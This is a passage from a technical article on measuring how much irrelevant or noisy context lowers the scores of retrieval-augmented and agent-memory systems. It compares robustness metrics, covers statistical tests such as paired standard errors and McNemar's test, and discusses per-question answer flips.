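Someone choosing a system for noisy input could ignore the drop and compare noisy scores. This avoids both problems, since it involves no division and no change of scale affects the ranking. But a high noisy score may only reflect general ability. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model whose accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 on a harder set of images with one whose accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. They would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points instead of 14. But the second still gets more of the harder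 images right, so it is the better choice for anyone who only needs correct answers.

The drop alone can also hide real improvements. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) uses the same subtraction as Mody and colleagues for systems that detect events in Bangla text. Training language models with the guidelines written for human annotators raised their scores on both clean news text and error-filled speech transcripts. But it did not consistently reduce the drop, because the clean score sometimes rose as much as the noisy one.

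The robustness score in *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark of questions about charts, depends on both the share of clean accuracy a model keeps and its noisy accuracy. If two models lose the same number of points, the one with the lower clean accuracy gets the lower score. This prevents weak models from looking robust, but the score doesn't show whether a model did badly because it was weak or because noise hurt it.

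*VanillaBench* (2026), which compares ordinary models with models hardened against attack, keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because the trade-off between them has two dimensions. Keeping the clean and noisy scores separate seems better for noise tests too, because readers can calculate the raw and relative drops from the two scores but can't recover the scores from a drop alone.

### Slopes and averages over several noise levels

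Testing at one noise level gives only one point on the curve of F1 against noise, and the curves for two systems can have different shapes. Some studies therefore test several noise levels and summarize the curve by its slope or by the average loss across levels, which is closely related to the area between the curve and the clean score.

In *Contextual Breach*, Saadat, Asad and Ishmam (2024) tested five older question-answering models on SQuAD passages with seven kinds of noise at five levels. Most of the noise was misspellings and similar damage, but one kind inserted random words, about one for every word in the passage at level 5. The table shows two of the models. The scores measure how close each answer is in meaning to the reference, and the last two columns use the paper's formulas.

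| Model | No noise | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average relative drop | Slope per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.765 | 0.654 | 0.590 | 0.551 | 0.524 | 0.504 | 26% | −0.050 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.882 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.631 | 0.563 | 25% | −0.080 |

The two models are almost equally robust by average relative drop, but BERT is clearly more robust by slope. BERT's score fell most at level 1 and then levelled off, while RoBERTa's kept falling at a fairly steady rate. RoBERTa would have looked more robust in a test at level 1 alone, and BERT in a test at level 5 alone, whether measured by raw or relative drop. RoBERTa had the higher score at every level.

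A slope has the same floor problem as a raw drop, since a model with a low clean score can't fall steeply for long. It also treats F1 as falling at a constant rate. In Muthyam's RAG experiment, F1 fell by 0.063 between 10% and 20% noise and by 0.043 between 20% and 30%, so the slope of 0.053 per step matches neither drop. The average relative drop depends on the noise level at which the test stops. If Saadat and colleagues had stopped at level 2, it would have been 19% for BERT and 12% for RoBERTa. Their formula also ignores the sign of each change, so a model that improved under noise would get a worse result than one that didn't change.

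Different noise levels can also add the same number of distractors. *RouteDRAG* (2026), which tests RAG on long documents with text and images, adds irrelevant items equal to 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the number retrieved, rounded down. For a system that retrieves five items, the six levels would add zero, zero, one, one, two and two distractors, which is only three different amounts of noise.

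### Comparing a system with its predicted score

Taori and colleagues proposed a different solution, which asks whether a system does better under harder conditions than its clean score would predict. They plotted the accuracy of 78 standard image classifiers on the usual ImageNet test and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of it. The points fell almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on one set predicted its accuracy on the other. They call the distance of a model above that line its effective robustness:

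effective robustness = actual noisy accuracy − noisy accuracy predicted from clean accuracy

A model with no special robustness scores about zero, however accurate it is. On ImageNetV2, even the largest exceptions were small. For example, a model trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line.

Effective robustness removes the advantage that weak systems get from a raw drop, but a system can score high on it and still be worse than the one it replaced. On a test using video frames, models hardened against attack averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet for one common type of network, the hardened versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the originals. They had lost so much clean accuracy that the line predicted even worse results. Taori and colleagues therefore also report "relative robustness", the change in noisy accuracy from the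 original model to the hardened one. This term is easy to confuse with one minus the relative drop.

A single straight line does not always fit the models' scores. Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend on ImageNet-A, a set of images that the model ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, scores rose rapidly with accuracy on ordinary images. Effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch on one dataset, so its effective robustness measures what pre-training on other data adds.

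Agent memory research has no such collection of baselines, but the four plain RAG results in the CraniMem paper can roughly illustrate the method. A straight line fitted to them predicts a noisy F1 of 0.044 plus 0.28 times the clean F1. This gives 0.11 for Mem0, which scored 0.198, and 0.13 for CraniMem on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.312. Both scored well above the line, CraniMem by more. But four points are far too few for a reliable line, and CraniMem's clean score lies outside their range.

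### Wrong answers and wordier answers

All these measures are calculated from F1, which can fall without any answer becoming less correct. The table shows how precision and recall changed under noise in the CraniMem experiment, as a percentage of their clean values.

| Model | System | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain RAG | −37% | −7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mem0 | −12% | +7% |
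| Qwen2.5-7B | CraniMem | −4% | −2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Plain RAG | −41% | −47% |
| Mistral-7B | Plain RAG | −53% | −50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain RAG | −59% | −57% |

If these scores count shared words, plain RAG on Qwen2.5-7B kept most of the right words under noise and added more unnecessary ones. If a reply contains a two-word reference answer and grows from 22 words to 34, recall stays at 1, precision falls from 0.09 to 0.06 and F1 falls from 0.17 to 0.11, although the reply is as correct as before. But the same scores could also come from a model that became less sure and named several candidates, or from one that wrote long wrong answers sharing a few words with the reference. Telling these cases apart would require reading the replies.

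On the other three models, plain RAG's recall fell about as much as its precision. Extra words cannot lower recall, so the replies with noisy context must have contained only about half as many of the reference words as the clean replies. This is stronger evidence that noise damaged the answers than anything in the Qwen2.5-7B results.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) show in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that F1 can fall even while answers improve. They gave four small open models up to five documents per question, all of which supported the answer, so there were no distractors. The questions were about made-up events, and the prompt asked for the shortest correct answer. When the documents came from different kinds of source, such as news reports and blogs, going from one document to five raised the share of correct answers, as judged by a language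 model, by 11 to 24 points. F1 drifted down over the same range because the answers got longer. Subtracting the five-document F1 from the one-document F1 would have suggested that the extra documents did harm.

The answering prompt can also affect F1 more than noise does. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations from LoCoMo and changed only the answering prompt. F1 was 18.7 with one prompt, 36.1 with another and 52.9 with a third that asked for terse answers. This 34-point range is more than twice the largest noise drop in the CraniMem paper. Using the same prompt in the clean and noisy conditions removes part of the problem, but noisy input can still make a model follow the prompt less closely.

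Recall does not penalize extra words, and *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found that it correlates better with human judgments than F1 does (0.60 against 0.47). But recall would be a poor replacement for F1 in a noise test, because a model that copied its entire prompt into the answer would get full recall whenever the prompt contained the evidence. Mem0's recall may likewise have risen under noise only because its replies got longer.

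### Abstentions, paraphrases and grading by a model

An abstention such as "not enough information" usually shares no words with the reference answer, so its F1 is 0. A wrong answer can score higher, as "Shirley Jones" does when the reference answer is "Shirley Temple". If noise makes one system abstain and another guess, the one that guesses may have the smaller drop. For many uses a confident error is worse than an abstention, so researchers should count abstentions separately.

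Correct paraphrases can also score 0. For example, "JFK" shares no word with "John F. Kennedy". If the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy" and a distractor calls him "JFK", the model could switch to "JFK" and its F1 would drop to 0, even though its answer is still correct.

Grading by a language model handles paraphrases better. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared several scoring methods with human judgments of 1,288 answers. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 (counting 0.5 or more as correct) and 0.85 for the best of three judging models. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had a lower F1 than the smaller Mistral 7B (26.1 versus 32.2). Yet the three judging models marked 85% to 89% of Mixtral's answers correct, and none rated it below Mistral 7B. A system with a low F1 can therefore still answer many questions correctly, and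 this may be true of plain RAG, whose clean score was 0.095.

A newer comparison suggests that judging models are now reliable enough for most purposes. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists, checked a judging model against human graders on 3,313 list items from three recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judge and the graders agreed on 92.8% of the items. But if a judge randomly rejected 7.2% of right answers and accepted 7.2% of wrong ones, every drop in accuracy would look about 14% smaller than it is.

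Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* warns that lenient instructions can reverse the ranking of memory systems on questions about conversations. Ross and colleagues' judge counts refusals as incorrect, so replacing F1 with a judge doesn't by itself separate refusals from wrong answers.

### Counting incorrect claims

Another approach is to look for errors that the retrieved text caused. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, have a language model split each reply into separate claims and check every claim against the reference answer and the retrieved passages. They sort the incorrect claims by origin:

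- **Relevant noise sensitivity** is the share of all claims that are incorrect but supported by a passage that also contains part of the right answer.
- **Irrelevant noise sensitivity** is the share that are incorrect but supported by a passage with none of the right answer.
- **Hallucination** is the share that are incorrect and supported by no retrieved passage.

With a word-matching search, 39.0% of GPT-4's claims were incorrect. Of these 39.0 points, 26.2 came from relevant passages, 4.1 from irrelevant ones and 8.7 from neither. In all eight systems tested, relevant passages caused several times as many errors as irrelevant ones. Distractor tests, which add only irrelevant passages, may therefore miss the more common problem of unhelpful text inside useful passages.

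The evaluation toolkit Ragas includes both noise sensitivities. Its *Noise Sensitivity* documentation gives an example answer about the Life Insurance Corporation of India with three claims. Two match the reference. The third, that the company contributes to the country's financial stability, is in a retrieved passage but not in the reference, so it counts as incorrect even though it may well be true, and the score is 1/3. As with F1, a system can score worse for saying more than the reference does, and a system that makes no claims can't have any counted as incorrect.

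A higher noise sensitivity doesn't always mean a worse system. When Ru and colleagues replaced the word-matching search with a better one that searches by meaning, GPT-4's relevant noise sensitivity rose from 26.2% to 28.9%, but its F1, which they calculate from claims instead of words, also rose, from 50.3 to 52.7. The better search found more of the needed facts, along with more unhelpful text. Noise sensitivity also comes from a single run, with no clean condition for comparison, so it can trace an incorrect claim to a passage but can't show whether the model would have answered correctly without that passage.

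## Is the gap larger than chance?

A different sample of 100 HotpotQA questions would have given Mody and colleagues slightly different clean and noisy F1 scores for CraniMem, and so a slightly different noise drop. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample of questions to another. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the result to 1.96 above it, and intervals built this way should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval for a noise drop includes zero, chance could explain the drop.

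### The standard error of a paired difference

A noise test asks the same questions twice, and a question that is hard in the clean condition is usually hard in the noisy one too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends working from the difference on each question instead of from the two averages. For each question, the researcher subtracts the noisy score from the clean one. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences and *n* is the number of questions, then:

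standard error of the drop = *s* / √*n*

When answers are simply right or wrong, each difference is 1 (the noise lost a right answer), −1 (it gained one) or 0. With *l* as the share of questions lost and *g* as the share gained, the drop is *l* − *g* and the formula becomes:

standard error of the drop = √((*l* + *g* − (*l* − *g*)²) / *n*)

The term *l* + *g* is the average squared difference, since 1 and −1 both square to 1. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance.

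Testing the same questions with and without noise makes the estimate of the drop much more precise. Suppose CraniMem's scores on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.323 and 0.312, were shares of right answers. The standard error of the drop would be 0.066 if the scores came from two separate sets of 100 questions, but 0.032 if they came from the same 100 questions and noise switched 10% of the answers between right and wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate a similar gain in precision for language models tested before and after compression.

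### What 100 questions can show

The CraniMem paper includes no per-question scores, so readers can't calculate the real standard errors. The illustration below treats answers as right or wrong and assumes that noise changes 10% of them, counting changes in both directions. The 10% is a plausible guess. When Kübler and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways, between 4% and 13% of its answers changed from right to wrong or back.

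If 10% of the answers change, the standard error is about 0.032. CraniMem's drop of 0.011 has an interval from −0.051 to 0.073, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Plain RAG's drop of 0.160 on Gemma is five times the standard error. The 10% assumption can't hold for that drop, because at least 16% of the answers must change to produce it. If exactly 16% changed, all for the worse, the standard error would be 0.037, and the drop would still be more than four times that.

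The table shows how the results for small drops depend on the assumption. The last column is the number of questions needed to distinguish CraniMem's drop of 0.011 from plain RAG's drop of 0.027 on the same model.

| Answers that change | Standard error | 95% interval for a drop of 0.011 | Questions to tell 0.011 from 0.027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.022 | −0.033 to 0.055 | about 3,000 |
| 10% | 0.032 | −0.051 to 0.073 | about 6,100 |
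| 20% | 0.045 | −0.077 to 0.099 | about 12,200 |

The conclusions about 0.011 and 0.160 hold under much weaker assumptions. If just one of the 100 answers changed from fully right to fully wrong, or the reverse, the standard error would be at least 0.0099, and the interval around 0.011 would include zero. For 0.160, the published averages limit how large the standard error can be, because the average squared difference can't exceed the sum of the average clean and noisy scores. That sum is 0.392 for plain RAG on Gemma, so the standard error is at most 0.061 and the interval starts no lower than 0.04. Both calculations also work for F1, where an answer can be partly right.

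Failing to distinguish a drop from zero doesn't show that the drop is zero. Mody and colleagues call CraniMem's drop of 0.004 on Qwen2.5-Coder "near zero", but if 10% of the answers changed, the true drop could also be about 0.066. To show that a drop is negligible, researchers can decide in advance how small it must be, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.02, this would take about 960 questions even if the measured drop were exactly zero.

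### Comparing the drops of two systems

Ranking two systems by noise drop is harder than detecting one drop, because both drops are uncertain. If noise changes the answers of the two systems independently, the variances add. Miller's sample-size formula then gives the number of questions:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per question / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The difference between 0.027 and 0.011 is 0.016, and if 10% of answers change, the variance is about 0.1 for each system, or 0.2 in total. The test therefore needs about 6,100 questions. CraniMem took 112 seconds per turn under noise on this model, so its noisy run alone would last almost eight days, even at one turn per question.

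Distinguishing CraniMem's drop from Mem0's drop of 0.036 would take about 2,500 questions under the same assumptions, so the ranking of the three systems on Qwen2.5-7B could easily be due to chance. The difference on Gemma is better supported, since plain RAG's drop exceeds CraniMem's by 0.145, which is two to three standard errors if noise changes 10% of CraniMem's answers.

The independence assumption probably makes these sample sizes too large, because part of the variation cancels if both systems do badly on the same questions. A researcher with all the scores can avoid the assumption by subtracting one system's drop from the other's on each question and applying the paired formula to the results.

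Large tests can detect small drops. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 items before and after compressing part of its working memory. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points, less than CraniMem's drop, and 9% of the answers changed. The standard error was 0.19 points, so the fall was clearly larger than chance.

### McNemar's test

When answers are scored right or wrong, McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. As an example, the table sorts the 147 pairs of answers from Fasolino's first experiment, in which a rounding error altered passages that should have stayed the same.

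| | Right from the copies | Wrong from the copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Right from the originals** | 101 | 14 |
| **Wrong from the originals** | 1 | 31 |

The test ignores the 132 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. If the copies were no different from the originals, each of the other 15 pairs would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value, which is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵, or about 0.001. A reviewer thought the split was too uneven to be random variation and asked for a search for errors, which uncovered the faulty rounding.

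By the same arithmetic, if ten answers change, a split of eight losses to two gains has a p-value of 0.11, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, while nine to one has a p-value of 0.02. With ten changes among 100 questions, the drop must therefore be at least 0.08 to pass the test.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which counts only splits between losses and gains that lean toward losses. When losses outnumber gains, this halves the p-value compared with a two-sided test. A one-sided test suits their work on compression because they are looking only for damage. Noise tests should usually be two-sided because irrelevant text sometimes raises scores.

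F1 scores need a different test, since an answer's score can fall from 0.8 to 0.5 without the answer clearly going from right to wrong. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. The researcher repeatedly swaps the clean and noisy labels on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the reshuffled drop is at least as large as the real one. Converting F1 to right or wrong with a cutoff also works, but it discards information and makes real drops harder to detect.

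### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but Fasolino's 147 pairs weren't. They came from 49 entries in a question list, each run once under each of three altering rules, and 12 of the entries repeated earlier questions. One question could therefore account for several of the 14 losses, which makes the p-value of 0.001 too small. For the intervals in the rebuilt test, Fasolino resampled the 37 distinct questions instead of the individual runs.

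Questions about the same passage or conversation cause a similar problem, because a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends the clustered standard error for this case. The researcher subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each group, and squares each group's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of those squares, divided by *n*. If 100 questions came from ten conversations, and the scores on all ten questions in a conversation always changed by the same amount, the test would give only as much information as ten independent questions, and the standard error would be about three times the ordinary one.

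On real data, Miller found that accounting for clustering multiplied the standard error of a model's score by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. This correction is relevant to noise tests that use SQuAD or LoCoMo, which ask several questions about each text. HotpotQA's questions are mostly separate, but if an agent's memory carries over from one question to the next, its scores on those questions may no longer be independent.

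In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of known accuracy and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Clustered intervals were also unreliable on small tests. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a broad assumption about the system's accuracy and update it with the results. A drop of 0.011 would still be indistinguishable from chance, since a wider interval would still include zero, but the conclusion about a borderline drop could change. They also warn against applying the usual formula to an F1 computed from counts pooled over the whole test. Token F1 is averaged over questions, so the paired formula does apply when there are enough questions.

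### Randomness in the answers and the distractors

A system can also give different answers to the same question. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed test items in one run and 8 in a second, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18. Choosing the most likely word at every step reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests are processed together. When Kübler and colleagues repeated a run with this setting, 1.3% of the scores changed overall, and 6.6% changed on a set of mathematics problems.

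Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. The paired standard error already includes both. Averaging scores over several answers to each question reduces only the first, but it can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by at least 8 points to be told apart in a paired comparison, but 2 to 4 points is enough if each model answers every question many times. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the system being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

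Repeated runs can't show whether a result would hold on other questions. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right on every run and another gets 52, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". A claim that a memory system is robust is about generalized accuracy, so its interval has to allow for the choice of questions.

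The choice of distractors is another source of variation in noise tests. If each question gets its own random distractors, the paired standard error includes this variation, because the draws are independent. If all the questions share one set, as they might when distractors go into a common memory, an unusually harmful set lowers every noisy score. The standard error doesn't include this variation, and adding questions doesn't reduce it.

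Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied a similar problem with choices such as the prompt's wording and the model that grades the answers. Ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that allowed for these choices. With more data, confidence intervals based on the ordinary standard errors became narrower and contained the true value less often. An experimenter who tests thousands of questions against a single set of distractors could underestimate uncertainty in the same way.

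### What to report

A noise drop needs a confidence interval, calculated from per-question differences and adjusted for groups of related questions. Publishing the per-question scores lets readers check the interval and make comparisons between systems that the original paper left out. At a minimum, a paper with right-or-wrong scores can report how many questions changed from right to wrong when noise was added and how many changed from wrong to right. These counts are enough for the paired formula and McNemar's test.

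Researchers should also repeat the noisy condition with several independent draws of distractors and report the drop for each. Ten draws with the same 100 questions still cover only 100 questions, so researchers should average each question's noisy scores across the draws before computing the interval. If all the questions share each set of distractors, the interval must also account for differences between draws.

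Finally, running the clean condition twice, as in Fasolino's rebuilt test, shows how large a gap appears without added noise. For an agent memory, the second run should start from an empty store and repeat both the writing to memory and the answering, because the models that filter and summarize incoming items can also vary between runs. If two clean runs of CraniMem differed by 0.01, its noise drop of 0.011 would not be evidence that distractors hurt its performance.

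## What does the average hide about individual answers?

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, and noise makes 12 correct answers wrong and 11 wrong answers correct. Accuracy falls by one point, although 23 answers changed. The drop would be the same if noise had made one correct answer wrong and left the other 99 unchanged.

An answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, is a prediction flip. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, sort questions into four groups to show what happens when a team replaces one retriever with another. The same table works for noise. If the system in the example gets 60 questions right in the clean condition, it looks like this:

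| | Right with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without noise** | 48 preserved | 12 broken |
| **Wrong without noise** | 11 fixed | 29 unchanged |

Studies divide the number of broken answers by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on updating models, divides by all the questions, which gives 12% here. Irankhah and Arif divide by the questions that were right before the change, which gives 20%. Dividing by all the questions makes a weak system look more robust than it is, because the system has few right answers to lose.

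The average F1 scores in the CraniMem paper don't show how many individual answers changed when noise was added. On Qwen2.5-7B, CraniMem scored 0.323 on clean input and 0.312 on noisy input. If these were shares of right answers to 100 questions, or about 32 and 31 right, noise might have made one right answer wrong and corrected none, or made all 32 wrong and corrected 31 others. The second case is unlikely, but the scores are also consistent with ten answers becoming wrong and nine becoming right.

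Many individual answers can change while the average stays steady. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compressing a model flipped up to 13.6% of its answers while accuracy barely moved. The most thorough evidence that irrelevant text has a similar effect comes from a July 2026 study of eight models.

### Measuring change question by question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) uses questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects; GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions; and SimpleQA Verified, which has questions with short factual answers. Each benchmark contributed 500 questions except GPQA-Diamond, which had 190 left after filtering.

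Zhang and colleagues used nonsense text as the noise, which can't contain a hint or a competing answer. They generated 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", and removed any that were common in English. They joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and put one before the question as a separate message.

Each model answered every question 20 times without a context and twice with each of the ten contexts, so both conditions had 20 trials. For each question, Zhang and colleagues then calculated:

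change = share of right answers with context − share without

This has the opposite sign to noise drop. A change of −0.03 averaged over a benchmark is a noise drop of 0.03. They summarize the changes with two measures:

instability = average size of the change, ignoring its sign

worst-tail degradation = average loss among the 10% of questions that lost most

In an invented example with ten questions, the share of right answers falls from 0.9 to 0.3 on one question, rises from 0.2 to 0.7 on another, and stays the same on the other eight. The average change is −0.01, which looks negligible, but instability is 0.11 and worst-tail degradation, which here covers a single question, is 0.60.

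Both measures come out above zero even if the added context has no effect. A model that gets a question right half the time might answer correctly 12 times in one batch of 20 and 8 times in the next. On average, two such batches with identical prompts differ by about 13 percentage points. Instability counts all of these chance differences as change, and worst-tail degradation selects the largest chance drops.

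To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in which the context had no effect, drawing the answers for both conditions from those the model gave without context. They then subtracted the average simulated result from the real one. This lowered GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on GPQA from 28.9 points to 12.2, so more than half of the original figure was sampling noise.

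The measures can also miss real effects, because each question's change is an average over ten contexts. If a model used to get a question right half the time, and five contexts made it always right while the other five made it always wrong, the average would show no change.

### Small average changes, large individual ones

The table shows the results on GPQA, after the correction. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

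| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
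| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on each of the four benchmarks, but its worst tail lost between 4.3 and 12.2 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points on GPQA on average and 53.2 in its worst tail. That tail has only 19 questions, so its losses lowered the overall score by about 5 points, and gains on other questions partly offset that drop.

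In the oddest case, nonsense text raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's GPQA accuracy by 8.5 points, which would be a noise drop of −8.5, yet accuracy fell by an average of 21.5 points on a tenth of the questions. Overall averages sometimes shifted too, as when DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

Scores on most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. A low figure can also reflect a low clean score. GPT-4.1's worst tail was 5.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, but this may be little more than a floor effect, because its clean score was only 3.8%.

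To test whether the worst tail was just a selection of unlucky questions, Zhang and colleagues chose the worst tenth of questions using half of the trials and measured its loss on the other half, since bad luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other. On GPQA, the loss measured this way was 15.6 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4) and 61.7 points for Mistral-Large-3 (40.0 to 74.8). Both intervals are wide, but they exclude zero.

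The split-sample figures are higher than the corrected ones in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that subtracting the simulated noise removes too much. The row for gpt-oss-120b also suggests this. It lists an instability of 1.2 beside an average change of −2.1, but the average size of a set of changes can't be smaller than the size of their average. The corrected measures are therefore better read as cautious estimates than exact ones.

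### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that some questions are fragile for every model. Across pairs of models, the correlation between changes on the same question averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the overlap between two models' most degraded tenths of questions (the number in both divided by the number in either) averaged 0.09, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

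Noisy measurements could hide a real correlation between models, but probably not a large one. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's MMLU-Pro trials in half, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average. By their calculation, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have measured at least 0.22. An engineer therefore can't use one model's failures to predict which questions another model will get wrong because of irrelevant text.

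The result also supports treating two models' drops as independent when calculating sample sizes. Memory systems running on the same model, like those in the CraniMem paper, might still have some flips in common.

A model's uncertainty is a slightly better guide to the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues counted GPT-5.4 as uncertain about a question if it was right on some trials without context and wrong on others. This uncertainty initially correlated at 0.66 with the squared size of the change. But both measures used the same 20 trials, and uncertain questions produce large chance differences, which inflated the correlation. With separate trials for each measure, it fell to 0.21. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to roughly 0.43, so some link remains, but it is much weaker than the initial correlation suggested. Uncertainty had almost no relation to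 whether the context helped or hurt, and ambiguity in the question's wording predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

The published examples show that a small difference in the model's working can separate a right answer from a wrong one. GPT-5.4 was asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without context, it first chose "A. 19", then worked through the sum, got 20 and switched to the right option. With nonsense in front of the question, it chose "A. 19" again, but this time wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Context helped on another question, which asked for a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. The model picked E with context, but without it picked Z, which isn't a vowel.

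Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA, 96.0% were wrong facts. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that in small open models, an irrelevant sentence weakens the model's support for the right answer, partly through a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

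### Context type, length, reasoning and training

Because real prompts aren't filled with random letters, Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random webpages and a conversation of 20 earlier questions and answers. All of them caused instability on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. The earlier questions caused the most, perhaps because they look most like the task. Nonsense produced the worst tail on MMLU-Pro but the mildest on SimpleQA. The changes in each question's results correlated across the kinds of text at 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so the affected questions only partly overlap.

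Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to flip some answers. GPT-5.4's tail of worst-affected answers kept growing as the context lengthened from 10 tokens to 10,000, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with context length. For GPT-5.4, the effects of 10 and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 across questions, but the correlation between the effects of 10 and 10,000 tokens was only 0.08.

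Even a little irrelevant text has an effect, so some of the instability may come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from the text being irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trailing space was enough to change a model's answer. Their own comparison was with repeats of an identical prompt, not with a prompt that had some other trivial edit. A control with harmless rewording would help to separate these two causes.

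The main results also come from models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to a low level sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst tail further. At the high setting, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but misread questions and wrongly applied rules remained. The figures in the table therefore probably overstate the degradation for anyone who runs these models with reasoning on.

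Some stages of training make this instability worse. Zhang and colleagues tested saved versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on MMLU with 1,000 tokens of context. They measured the probability of the right option directly, so the results have no sampling noise. Instability appeared gradually during pretraining as accuracy rose. It jumped early in the next stage and then settled. It rose again when the developers trained the model on example answers and on preferences between answers.

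Gemma 4 12B has the same pattern, and an average would hide it completely. The table compares the base model with the version trained to follow instructions.

| Version | Accuracy without context (%) | Average change | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.5 | −0.5 | 24.5 |
| Instruction-trained | 78.5 | −0.1 | 40.7 |

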